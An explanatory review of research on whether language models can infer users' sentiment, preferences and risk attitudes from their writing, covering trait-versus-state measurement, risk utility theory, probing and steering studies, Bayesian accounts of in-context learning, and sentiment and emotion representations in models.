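# Whether Language Models Can Infer Users' Sentiment, Preferences and Risk Attitudes from What They Write

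## What it means to infer a hidden trait from conversation

A language model is a program that has learned to predict text from large amounts of writing, and a chatbot is a language model further trained to answer requests. People reveal more in their requests than they state. Someone who asks how to word a complaint may be angry, and someone who asks three times whether a fare is refundable may dislike taking chances. A model might infer this, rightly or wrongly, and adjust its answers.

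In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) suggest that AI agents might learn a user's attitude to risk from ordinary conversation. These agents carry out complex tasks with little supervision, so they have to make uncertain choices for somebody else. In one example, Nate and Kate are each choosing between a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations and a mediocre one that does. Both like the fashionable restaurant more than twice as much and put the chance of getting a table there at 50%. Nate tries his luck, while Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant that knew their tastes and the odds would still need to know their attitudes to risk to choose for either of them. If a user frequently asks about worst-case scenarios, they suggest, the agent could infer that she is generally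 risk averse. As a precedent, they cite a model that learned to tell positive from negative product reviews. They add in a footnote that they knew of no existing research on how risk attitudes show up in natural language.

Inferring a risk attitude from conversation differs from detecting sentiment in a product review. People write reviews to convey an opinion of the product, whereas a risk attitude belongs to the person and should still hold next month, when the subject is a pension. Clatterbuck and colleagues themselves prefer to start with a simpler method, asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and then sorting them into broad classes. Inference from conversation is worth having only if it adds to what that one question reveals or spares the user from answering it.

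### Traits, states and preferences

Psychologists distinguish traits from states. *Moving From Bilingual Traits to States* (Salig, Valdés Kroff and colleagues, 2021) borrows its definitions from clinical psychology. A trait is an "attribute of a person" that stays relatively stable across time and situations, while a state is an "attribute of a person-in-a-situation" and typically passes. Two people equally prone to anxiety can get different scores on the same test because one of them has had a bad day. A hidden trait here means one that a reader must infer from the text because the text does not state it.

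Researchers who use questionnaires can choose whether to ask about a trait or a state. According to *On the importance of being clear about the level of analysis*, they usually measure a trait once, with questions about typical behaviour, and a state repeatedly, with questions about the present moment. A conversation offers no such choice. A user who asks what can go wrong with an anaesthetic the evening before an operation is probably worried about the operation. If she asks similar questions about a mortgage, a hiking route and a used car over several months, the evidence for a trait is much stronger. *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory* treats a score on one occasion as the sum of the trait, the effect of the situation and measurement error. Data from a single occasion cannot separate the first two, so anyone who infers a trait from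 one chat is assuming that the situation had little effect.

Sentiment is the positive or negative attitude that a text expresses, which may differ from what the writer feels. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to label 729 of their own posts with emotions from a list of 28 categories, including "neutral". Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Their agreement with the users' own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The models, which date from 2024 or earlier, did better than the human readers on most emotions, and newer ones may do better. But the task was lenient, because the users marked the emotions they thought their posts expressed, which may not be everything they felt.

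Clatterbuck and colleagues separate stated preferences, which a person reports, from revealed preferences, which best explain what the person does. The two can conflict, as when a man who describes himself as careful drives too fast. A question about worst cases fits neither category well, because the user has not described herself or made a choice yet. At most it points to an implicit preference, one that a user never states but that her requests make likely. A model could guess quite accurately how users describe themselves and still mispredict their choices, so a test of inferred preferences has to specify which counts as the right answer.

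### Risk attitude

A risk attitude is how a person weighs possible losses and gains when outcomes are uncertain, and it ranges from risk-averse to risk-seeking. Suppose someone can choose between a sure $50 and a gamble with a 50% chance of $110 and otherwise nothing. The gamble pays $55 on average, so a risk-neutral person would take it, but many people would take the sure $50.

The standard account explains their choice with utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to the person. If the utility of a sum of money is its square root, the sure $50 has a utility of about 7.07. The gamble, an even chance of $110 or nothing, has an expected utility of half the square root of 110, or about 5.24, so the person prefers the sure $50. Squaring 5.24 converts it back into money and shows that the gamble is worth about as much to them as a certain $27.50, half its average payout. The prize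 would have to rise to $200 before they were indifferent between the gamble and the sure $50.

The square-root curve is concave, so each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before. Within expected utility theory, risk aversion can be nothing more than this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak objects that people can make the same cautious choice for different reasons. Her Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Her Bob enjoys the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of $50 than risk ending up with nothing. In Buchak's theory, someone like Bob gives extra weight to the worse outcomes, which her working example models by squaring the probability of doing better. For the gamble above, that gives a quarter of $110, which is again $27.50. The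 two accounts give the same value for this gamble but not for all others. For a coin-flip between $50 and $160, the person with the square-root curve would accept about $97 in place of the gamble, and Bob would accept $77.50.

A model that infers risk attitudes from text may correctly label two writers "risk averse" even though they would make different choices at their next decision. Clatterbuck and colleagues concentrate on the attitude that gives most weight to avoiding bad outcomes. Of the different risk attitudes, this is the one that a habit of asking about worst cases would most plausibly reveal, although people who fully intend to take a risk also ask what could go wrong.

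### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

The claim that a model "knows" a user is risk averse can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often presented as evidence for another.

The most basic claim is that a person's writing contains information about the trait. Testing this requires writers whose trait has been measured independently, and a method that predicts the measurement from the text of writers it has not seen before. A simple method that uses word and character counts, with no language model, gives the text baseline. If the text contains no information about the writer's trait, no model can recover the trait from that text. A positive result can still be misleading. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite evidence, which some researchers dispute, that women are on average more risk averse than men. If that is true, text that reveals the writer's gender carries a little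 information about risk attitude, so a method could beat chance without detecting anything about how that particular person treats risk.

A separate claim is that the model can report the trait when asked. The evidence for this is how well the model's answer matches the same independent measurement. A failure is hard to interpret because the model may have been trained to decline questions about its users' personal characteristics.

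Then there is the claim that the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, encode the trait. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict the trait from the activations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little without two reference points. The floor is what simple features of the input already predict, and the ceiling is what the whole input allows anyone to predict. The informative quantity is the fraction of the gap that the probe recovers:

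(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Garg's controlled experiment, small networks had to combine the results of several simulated studies. When the data changed, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The highest score the data allowed also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the fraction recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the drop reflects less information in the data rather than a loss inside the network. Garg also re-examined four well-known probing studies of language models, one of them on users' demographics, and found that the input text alone largely explains some of their results.

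What a model encodes about a user may be a guess. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) studies who the model "believes" the user to be, which may differ from who the user is. If the guess is wrong, a probe can accurately recover what the model encodes and still give a false description of the user.

The most demanding claim is that the model uses the trait when it answers, which probes cannot establish. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, called the disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats decodability as correlational evidence. To test whether the model uses the trait, researchers have to intervene on the model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from a model's internal representation and looks for a change in its predictions. Steering changes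 the activations to see whether the output moves as predicted. Both methods need a control, since any damage to a network may alter its output. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes one such control, which removes the same number of directions from the representation but picks them at random.

A model's correct report of a trait also doesn't show that the model uses that information when it acts. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes agents in a simulated grid of rooms that correctly reported a wall in one direction and moved that way anyway. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about models playing people with assigned traits, which may state a trait correctly when asked but make choices that don't draw on the same representation.

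A probe can detect a trait that a model rarely states when asked directly but reveals in other responses. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested three small open models on template-based conversations in which a simulated user never mentions age, gender, race or social class but asks about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that stereotypes link to some group. In Google's Gemma 2, the probe classed the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content, against 7.4% of conversations without stereotypes. When asked directly about the user's demographics, none of the models named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time. Their responses to indirect requests revealed more. After one such conversation, the user asked Meta's Llama 3.1 for a story about attending a festival of "my culture", and the model wrote about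 Korean street food and K-pop.

Direct questions alone would therefore have suggested that the models assumed nothing about the user. The steering results were mixed. When users had stated their group and then talked about things stereotypical of another, pushing the activations toward the stated group made the models mention that group more often, as predicted. When users had not stated a group, pushing the activations toward "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group more often in answers to indirect questions. The activations the probe reads therefore affect what the models write, but steering them did not simply remove the assumption. Because the conversations came from templates rather than real users, the experiment could not show whether any of these inferences would be correct.

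### How to read the scores

Accuracy, the share of people a method classifies correctly, depends on how common each class is. In lottery experiments by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk averse, depending on the condition. Calling everyone risk averse would have been right equally often without using any text, and this accuracy is called the majority baseline. An accuracy of 75% would be 19 percentage points above the baseline in the condition with the fewest risk-averse participants and 6 points below it in the condition with the most.

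For traits that vary by degree, researchers usually report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other explains, so an r of 0.27 explains about 7%. If both measures follow a bell curve, a method with that correlation places about 59 people in 100 on the correct side of the average, compared with 50 by chance. That might be useful to an advertiser with a million customers, but it is too weak for an agent investing one person's savings to rely on.

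Low correlations can also come from poor measurement. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, the remainder being noise. Noise on either side lowers the correlation a study can observe:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

*Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments* gives an example with an observed correlation of 0.50 and reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70. The square root of the product of the reliabilities is about 0.75, and dividing 0.50 by this gives an estimated true correlation of 0.67. Even if the two traits were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would be only about 0.75. A test's reliability also depends on who takes it. Krajcsi points out that it is lower in a group of similar people, such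 as university students, because there are fewer real differences to detect.

The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates it uses. In *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, an analysis of attractiveness ratings, an observed correlation of 0.70 became 0.96 with one published estimate of reliability and 0.83 with another. Correcting for both measures can also overstate how well a model performs. Suppose that in the example above the reliability of 0.80 belongs to a risk questionnaire and the 0.70 to a language model's estimates. Correcting for noise in the questionnaire is fair, and raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.56. But noise in the model's estimates is part of the model's error, and would affect the decisions of any agent acting on them.

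## Why predicting text could teach a model about its writers

Most of the text that language models learn from is not labelled with its writer's mood, tastes or attitude to risk. The training task is still a reason to expect models to pick up these traits. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training penalises it by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Over many documents, the average penalty is lowest for a model that gives the true probabilities, and these depend on who is writing.

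### A mixture of writers

Suppose that writers come in several types and that the text does not state which type wrote it. The best prediction of the next word is then an average over the types, each weighted by its probability given the text so far:

p(next word | text) = Σ p(next word | type, text) × p(type | text)

The sum is over all types. By Bayes' rule, the weight p(type | text) is proportional to the share of writers of that type times the probability that such a writer would have produced the text so far.

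Suppose a reviewer is equally likely to be pleased or displeased with a purchase. Pleased reviewers write "arrived late" with probability 0.1 and displeased ones with probability 0.3. If the phrase appears, the probability that the reviewer is displeased becomes 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75. This changes the prediction for later words. If pleased reviewers write "returned" with probability 0.02 and displeased ones with probability 0.2, the probability of "returned" is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.11 before "arrived late" and 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.155 after it. If "returned" then appears, the probability that the reviewer is displeased rises to about 0.97. The calculation never uses a label for how the reviewer felt.

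The formula determines what a perfect predictor outputs but not how it computes that output. A table that stored 0.155 for "returned" after "arrived late" would give the same output without representing displeasure, but it would need an entry for every possible text. The probabilities of the two types can summarise a review of any length. In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) show that the activations of a perfect predictor must contain a summary of the text that predicts the next word as well as the whole text does. If each word depends only on the hidden type, the probabilities of the types are such a summary. A network could still store the information in another form, so experiments are needed to find out whether it stores these probabilities.

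In real text, words also depend on their neighbours, which the simple version of the argument leaves out. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) therefore tested the argument in *Deep de Finetti* on a document's topics, which depend little on word order. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on artificial documents that mixed five topics. In the easiest condition, a probe of its activations identified the main topic of 83% of documents, against 87% for a statistical topic model. A classifier trained directly on the words reached 86%, so the transformer had kept information that was already easy to get from the words. Probes also recovered topics from GPT-2, BERT and Llama 2, which were trained on ordinary text.

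### From topics to people

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) extends the argument to the people who wrote the text. A person's beliefs and desires lead them to form an intention to communicate something, which they put into words, but the model is trained only on the words. Andreas claims that models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, which then influence the text the models produce. Andreas acknowledges that this account is simplified. It leaves out emotion, among other things.

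Andreas illustrates both claims with a toy encyclopedia in which each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without any information about their authors. A probe of the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author's type in new articles with 98% accuracy.

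That is about the best accuracy possible. If each token is one proposition and the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, the first five propositions all come from the same set in one out of 16 articles by O-type authors. At that point, these authors can't be distinguished from A-types or B-types, which limits accuracy over all three types to about 98%. When Andreas set the network's initial activations to their average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

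The example makes the inference easy because there are only three types and they disagree sharply, whereas a cautious traveller and a bold one might write almost the same hotel review. For real models, Andreas relies on a few narrow cases. One is the product-review model that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite as a precedent, in which a single unit tracked sentiment. Another tested models on questions that people often answer wrongly. Their share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. The first prompt stated the writer's aim, so the models didn't have to infer it. The second comes closer to requiring inference, although a model that simply continued with similar text would produce the same result.

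### What the theorem requires

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) use the averaging formula to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. For instance, given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In their account, every training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual order of facts in a short biography, and the model infers which concept the examples share. They prove that as the number of examples grows, the weight of every wrong concept approaches zero relative to that of the right one, and the model's top answer becomes the best possible one.

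The proof assumes that a hidden Markov model generates each document. Such a model moves at random between hidden conditions and emits a token at each step. The proof also assumes that the language model fits its training text exactly and that the right concept appears in that text. Finally, each example must carry enough information about the concept to outweigh the confusion caused by the unnatural jumps between examples.

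Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial documents with five concepts. Accuracy improved with more examples and with longer ones. In-context learning failed when the training documents all shared one concept, and when the prompts used concepts absent from training. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%.

If the concept is a type of writer, the theorem gives conditions under which a long enough text would identify that type. It does not show that real models learn concepts of personality, as opposed to topic or genre.

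Real models also depart from exact Bayesian updating. Suppose a model has seen the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and has to predict the 51st. If it first invents results for other patients, its prediction should stay the same on average, because invented results add no information. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) found that Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 broke this rule in some settings, and their predictions drifted as the invented sequences grew longer. Those models are now old, and rough updating could still track a writer's type, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's internal probabilities as calibrated estimates of what a user is like.

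### Belief states inside transformers

An ideal reader of text from a hidden Markov model would keep a running probability for each hidden condition, called a belief state. In Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, the question is whether transformers do the same. The update works like the one in the review example, except that the hidden condition can change between tokens:

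new belief = (old belief × T) / (sum of the entries of old belief × T)

Here the belief is a list of probabilities, and each entry in the table T is the probability of emitting the observed token while moving from one condition to another.

Shai and colleagues studied a process with three hidden conditions, so each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this process, the possible points form a fractal. The researchers trained a transformer only to predict the next token, then fitted a linear map from its activations to the correct belief states. The map's outputs reproduced the fractal, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled which activations were paired with which belief states.

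A second process emitted two random bits followed by a third that depended on both. In this process, different belief states often give the same prediction for the next token and differ only in their predictions for later ones. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where R² is the share of variation explained) but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). So the network had kept information that would only matter for later tokens. A language model might similarly keep track of a writer's caution through paragraphs where that caution doesn't affect the wording.

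Shai and colleagues suggest treating different users as separate components of the process that generates the training text. A model would then have to infer which component it is reading and what condition that component is in, which closely parallels the distinction between a trait and a state. Shai and colleagues did not test this idea, or whether their networks used the belief states. Their processes had three to five hidden conditions and two or three possible tokens.

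Later work fills some of these gaps. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Probes recovered the belief states with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and the process. Replacing the belief state in the activations with an unrelated one made the predictions much worse, while control edits that kept the correct belief did little harm. This is evidence that the models use the belief state to make predictions. But each sequence was 20,000 tokens long, and predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to settle. Few users write that much in one conversation, though a model reading English has the advantage of having seen English before.

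*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) describes a test closer to ordinary language. One model wrote natural-looking text while Jerpelea steered it in one of eight directions, changing direction about every 20 tokens. A second model, with 110 million parameters, was trained only on this text. A probe of its activations identified the current direction for 58% of tokens, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was produced. Each token carried only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence, roughly enough to shift the odds by 5 to 10%, so a model can learn to track a hidden variable from many faint clues. But the variable was artificial and changed too often to resemble a lasting trait.

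The evidence is weaker for hidden variables that occur naturally in language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for belief states in a large pretrained model. The search found only one candidate supported by both prediction and intervention.

### An experiment with a known maximum

For most human traits, nobody knows how much a model should be able to recover, but this can be calculated for the hidden variable in Garg's experiment on combining simulated studies. Each study reports an estimate of the same underlying effect, along with the variance due to its limited sample. The true effects also differ from study to study, and the variance of those differences is the hidden variable. The network has to predict the underlying effect without seeing it.

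Knowing the hidden variance would help because the ideal weight of a study is 1 / (sampling variance + hidden variance). If two studies have sampling variances of 0.1 and 0.9 and the hidden variance is zero, the more precise study should get 90% of the weight. If the hidden variance is 0.5, that share drops to 70%. The only clue to the hidden variance is how much more widely the reported estimates scatter than they would from sampling variance alone.

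Probes recovered the hidden variance from the largest network with an R² of 0.64. The exact maximum, given everything the network saw, was 0.76. The sampling variances alone contain no information about the hidden variance, so the baseline was zero and the probes achieved 84% of that maximum. The network had learned to represent the hidden variance, which it had never seen, because that variance helped with the task.

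The smallest network, with about 3,300 parameters, did not learn this reliably, and even the largest had fewer than 800,000. All of them predicted numbers rather than words, and Garg did not test whether they used the variance they represented. The experiment therefore supports the general principle but does not show whether any particular human trait meets the principle's conditions.

### Where the argument weakens

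Garg proves that a probe can find nothing beyond simple features of the input when the target hardly depends on the hidden variable or when the input reveals little about that variable. Both conditions can arise with a user's traits.

Training encourages a model to learn a writer's trait only if the trait helps it predict text, and the gain may be small. In the review example, a model that ignored "arrived late" and kept giving "returned" a probability of 0.11 would increase its average penalty at that word by only about 0.009. Many other patterns would reduce the penalty more, and a model of limited size would learn those first. A chatbot also writes the reply, not the user's next message, so the user's attitude to risk helps it predict the reply only if people who answer such questions adapt to that attitude, as a travel agent might.

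The clues to a trait may also be weak. Suppose that cautious and bold writers are equally common, and that cautious ones use a certain kind of phrase 1.5 times as often. One such phrase raises the probability that the writer is cautious from 50% to 60%. It takes eight to pass 95%, if each is independent evidence.

No amount of text can separate two types that write identically. If people who dislike risk and people with a sick relative wrote alike in every respect, including how they asked about refunds, the ratio of their weights would never change. The same holds for Buchak's two kinds of caution if they sound the same in conversation. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) treats this as a question of identifiability, which is whether text determines the hidden concepts uniquely or only narrows them to a set of equivalent alternatives. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden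 processes can generate the same text, and expect a network to learn the smallest one. A model's "types" would then be groups of people who write alike, and these need not match the traits psychologists measure.

The writers of the training text also differ from the people who use a chatbot. Suppose 10% of users are displeased, rather than the 50% in the review example, and that pleased and displeased people use each phrase as often as before. After "arrived late", the correct probability that the user is displeased is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.09), or 25%. A model that kept the reviewers' proportions would put it at 75%. The wording may change too, since people write differently when asking a machine for help than when warning other shoppers. The theorem of Xie and colleagues still holds under some mismatch between prompts and training text, but only if the clues are strong enough to outweigh it.

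Developers then train the model further, which can change what it infers and how it uses those inferences. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated users who choose flights. Each user has fixed, hidden preferences about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user preferred. An ideal assistant would use these choices to update its beliefs about the user's preferences.

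Without further training, Google's Gemma 2, a 2024 model with nine billion parameters, matched the ideal assistant's recommendations about as often as random guessing would, which is one time in three. Predicting ordinary text had not been enough to teach it the task. The match rate rose to 69% after training on the users' actual choices, and to 84% after training on the ideal assistant's recommendations. Those recommendations are sometimes wrong about the user, but they reflect what the evidence supports at each point.

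Probes found beliefs about the user's preferences in both trained versions, and the second version's were closer to the ideal assistant's. The version trained on actual choices also held more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. When Tsvilodub and colleagues transferred the other version's beliefs into it, its agreement with the ideal assistant rose but stayed below 84%. The two kinds of training produced different beliefs about the same users and different ways of acting on them.

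## Sentiment found inside models trained only on text

### The sentiment unit

The product-review model that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite as a precedent comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The model, a 4,096-unit network of an older type than the transformer, was trained on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. It was trained only to predict the next byte, which in English is usually one character. It processed each review byte by byte, and its activations served as a running summary of the text so far. It never received labels for positive and negative reviews.

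Radford and colleagues then fitted a simple classifier to the activations, using labelled film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It classified 91.8% of new sentences correctly, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, a combination of 30 models. A few hundred labelled sentences were enough to beat every earlier result. When labels were few, the classifier did best if training pushed the weights of unhelpful units to zero, which suggested that most of the 4,096 units were irrelevant to the task. When the researchers inspected the weights, they found a single unit that tracked sentiment.

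On film reviews from the website IMDB, the unit's final values formed two well-separated clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off on this unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, and using all 4,096 units raised that only to 92.88%. The accuracy was not remarkable, since a classifier trained on short word sequences from labelled reviews had already reached 91.87%, but it was surprising that the network had formed the unit without any labels.

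Radford and colleagues also had the network write new reviews while they held the unit at its positive extreme (+1) or its negative extreme (−1). The samples included "Best hammock ever!" at +1 and "A waste of time and money." at −1. Some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The results indicate that the unit influenced what the network wrote, but they are sample reviews rather than a measured success rate.

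The results were weaker on other kinds of text. On Yelp's reviews of local businesses, the full set of units reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below the 95.64% of a classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases. Accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples increased ten-thousandfold. Radford and colleagues suggest that the network, trained on product reviews, had learned little about hospitality or atmosphere and gave too much weight to the last few sentences of a long review. The network did worse still at judging how closely related two sentences describing images or videos were. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.86 for an earlier model trained on books. Radford and colleagues concluded that what a network represents depends heavily on the text it learns from.

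They could not explain why a single unit came to track sentiment, though they thought the network's design might have encouraged it. Zhang and Zhong (2025) point out in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* that later research found emotional content spread across many neurons.

### Sentiment directions in transformers

In transformers, researchers usually look for a direction instead of a single unit. A direction is a weighted combination of many activations that gives each token a score. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of small open models. They used template film reviews with only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, and five methods produced similar directions. The score depended on context. In "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" scored as negative in the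 first layers of GPT-2 and as positive several layers later, once the model had taken the negation into account.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the models use this direction by pairing positive and negative review phrases of equal length. They replaced one phrase's score along the direction with the other's and left the rest of the activations unchanged. This reversed Pythia's classification in 53.5% of pairs, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. But they had found that direction by searching for the one that changed the model's answers most. Directions found by simpler methods reversed the classification in only 12% to 17% of pairs.

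In another experiment, they removed the direction from every token at every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62% on reviews that the model had previously classified correctly, while removing random directions changed it by less than one point. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model must have been storing a summary of the preceding words there.

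The same kind of storage helped Pythia distinguish between two characters' preferences. In one set of short stories, one character loves parties and the other hates them, both are invited to a gala, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". Changing the activations at the commas after each character's preference shifted the prediction about as much as changing the words that stated the preference.

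Models represent more about sentiment than a single direction captures. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) described 221 events both positively and negatively, in four tones and for four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference between the representations of positive and negative versions pointed in almost the same direction for every tone and audience. Yet removing that direction left 83% to 91% of the difference between a typical pair of texts. Both can be true because averaging cancels out whatever is peculiar to one pair. Some of the remaining difference varied consistently with tone and audience. Steering Llama along the part related to tone changed how its answers sounded, but 98.7% of them kept the requested sentiment. A model that still classifies reviews correctly after losing one sentiment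 direction may therefore be using other information about sentiment.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, examined how much two small Qwen2.5 models use the sentiment information they encode. They used labelled Reddit comments to find directions for eight emotions in the models' activations, then classified tweets as positive or negative using only each tweet's scores on those directions. These classifiers were right 89% and 91% of the time, compared with 53% and 54% for classifiers using random directions. Removing all the emotion directions lowered the models' own accuracy on tweets from about 87% to 78%.

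That drop may partly reflect the size of the disturbance, since removing the emotion directions altered the activations much more than removing the same number of random ones. When Khan and colleagues matched the size of the disturbances, the drop was only 2.4 and 1.1 points larger for emotion directions than for random ones. But they did this by removing only part of the emotion component, roughly 40% in the smaller model and 20% in the larger, judging by the average disturbances they report. The first comparison therefore probably overstates how much the models rely on these directions, and the matched comparison probably understates it. On film reviews, the matched comparison showed no effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

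### The user's emotion and the model's own

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They then calculated an "emotion vector" for each emotion by averaging the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracting the average for all emotions. The main dimension along which the vectors differed ran from negative to positive emotions. Across 45 emotion words, positions on this dimension correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.

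Models can develop this structure without chatbot training. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on a version of Google's Gemma 2 trained only to predict text and found a correlation of 0.72. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) gives values of 0.76 and 0.83 for two smaller open models. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found emotion directions that held across eight datasets in five languages. Part of the structure comes from the meanings of individual words. In Hollowell's study, the correlation was already 0.48 in Gemma's embeddings, the fixed numbers that represent each token before the model takes context into account. These correlations describe what a model has learned about emotion words, which is different from recognising what a particular user feels.

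Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors distinguish the user's emotion from the emotion in the model's reply. They wrote eight messages that would normally call for a reply in a different mood, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. The emotion that the vectors measure changed with the speaker. Scores at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to those at the start of the reply (r = 0.11). Scores at the start of the reply also predicted the emotion in the rest of the reply better than scores at the end of the user's message did (0.87 against 0.59).

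Even on the user's own words, though, the scores do not always reflect the user's mood. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the stated dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the score for "terrified" rose in the model's later layers, although the user sounded just as cheerful. The researchers attribute the rise to the model's assessment of the situation.

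They also generated conversations, choosing the human's and the AI's emotions independently. Using probes, they found two sets of directions, nearly at right angles to each other, one representing the emotion of whoever is speaking and the other representing the emotion of the other participant. They found the same directions when they renamed the participants "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model can thus keep the user's emotion separate from its own character's, but it does so with a general representation of speakers that isn't specific to users.

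Emotions that a speaker conceals were harder to detect. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe on dialogues that first described a character's emotion and then showed the character expressing it, hiding it or talking about something else. The probe chose among 15 emotions, so guessing would have been right about 7% of the time. It was right 76% of the time when the character hid the emotion and 39% of the time when the character discussed a neutral topic. But when they applied the probe to ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues, and they found no good evidence of a lasting representation of any character's emotional state.

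A model may not need such a representation, because a transformer can attend to earlier parts of a conversation when they become relevant. Zhang and Zhong report that the emotional tone of an opening message remained detectable for hundreds of tokens in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. Hundreds of tokens cover much less time than the months over which a trait should hold.

In steering experiments, adding the "blissful" emotion vector to the description of an activity made Claude more likely to choose that activity, and adding the "hostile" vector made it less likely. This is good evidence that the vectors affect the model's own choices, but it does not show whether the model adapts its answers to a user's emotion.

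### What the text expresses and what the writer feels

Most of these studies took their labels from readers, from models or from the instructions used to generate a text. For example, Zhang and Zhong used Qwen3-32B to sort about 400,000 Reddit-style texts into six emotions and a neutral category. The same model had written or rewritten about 40% of the texts. Probes of Qwen3-8B matched the labels from Qwen3-32B 81% of the time and the smaller model's own answers matched them 79% of the time, so larger models' answers can reflect nearly all the information that a probe finds. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the figures were 72% and 51%. But these scores measure agreement with Qwen3-32B, which could make the same mistakes about writers' emotions as the smaller models.

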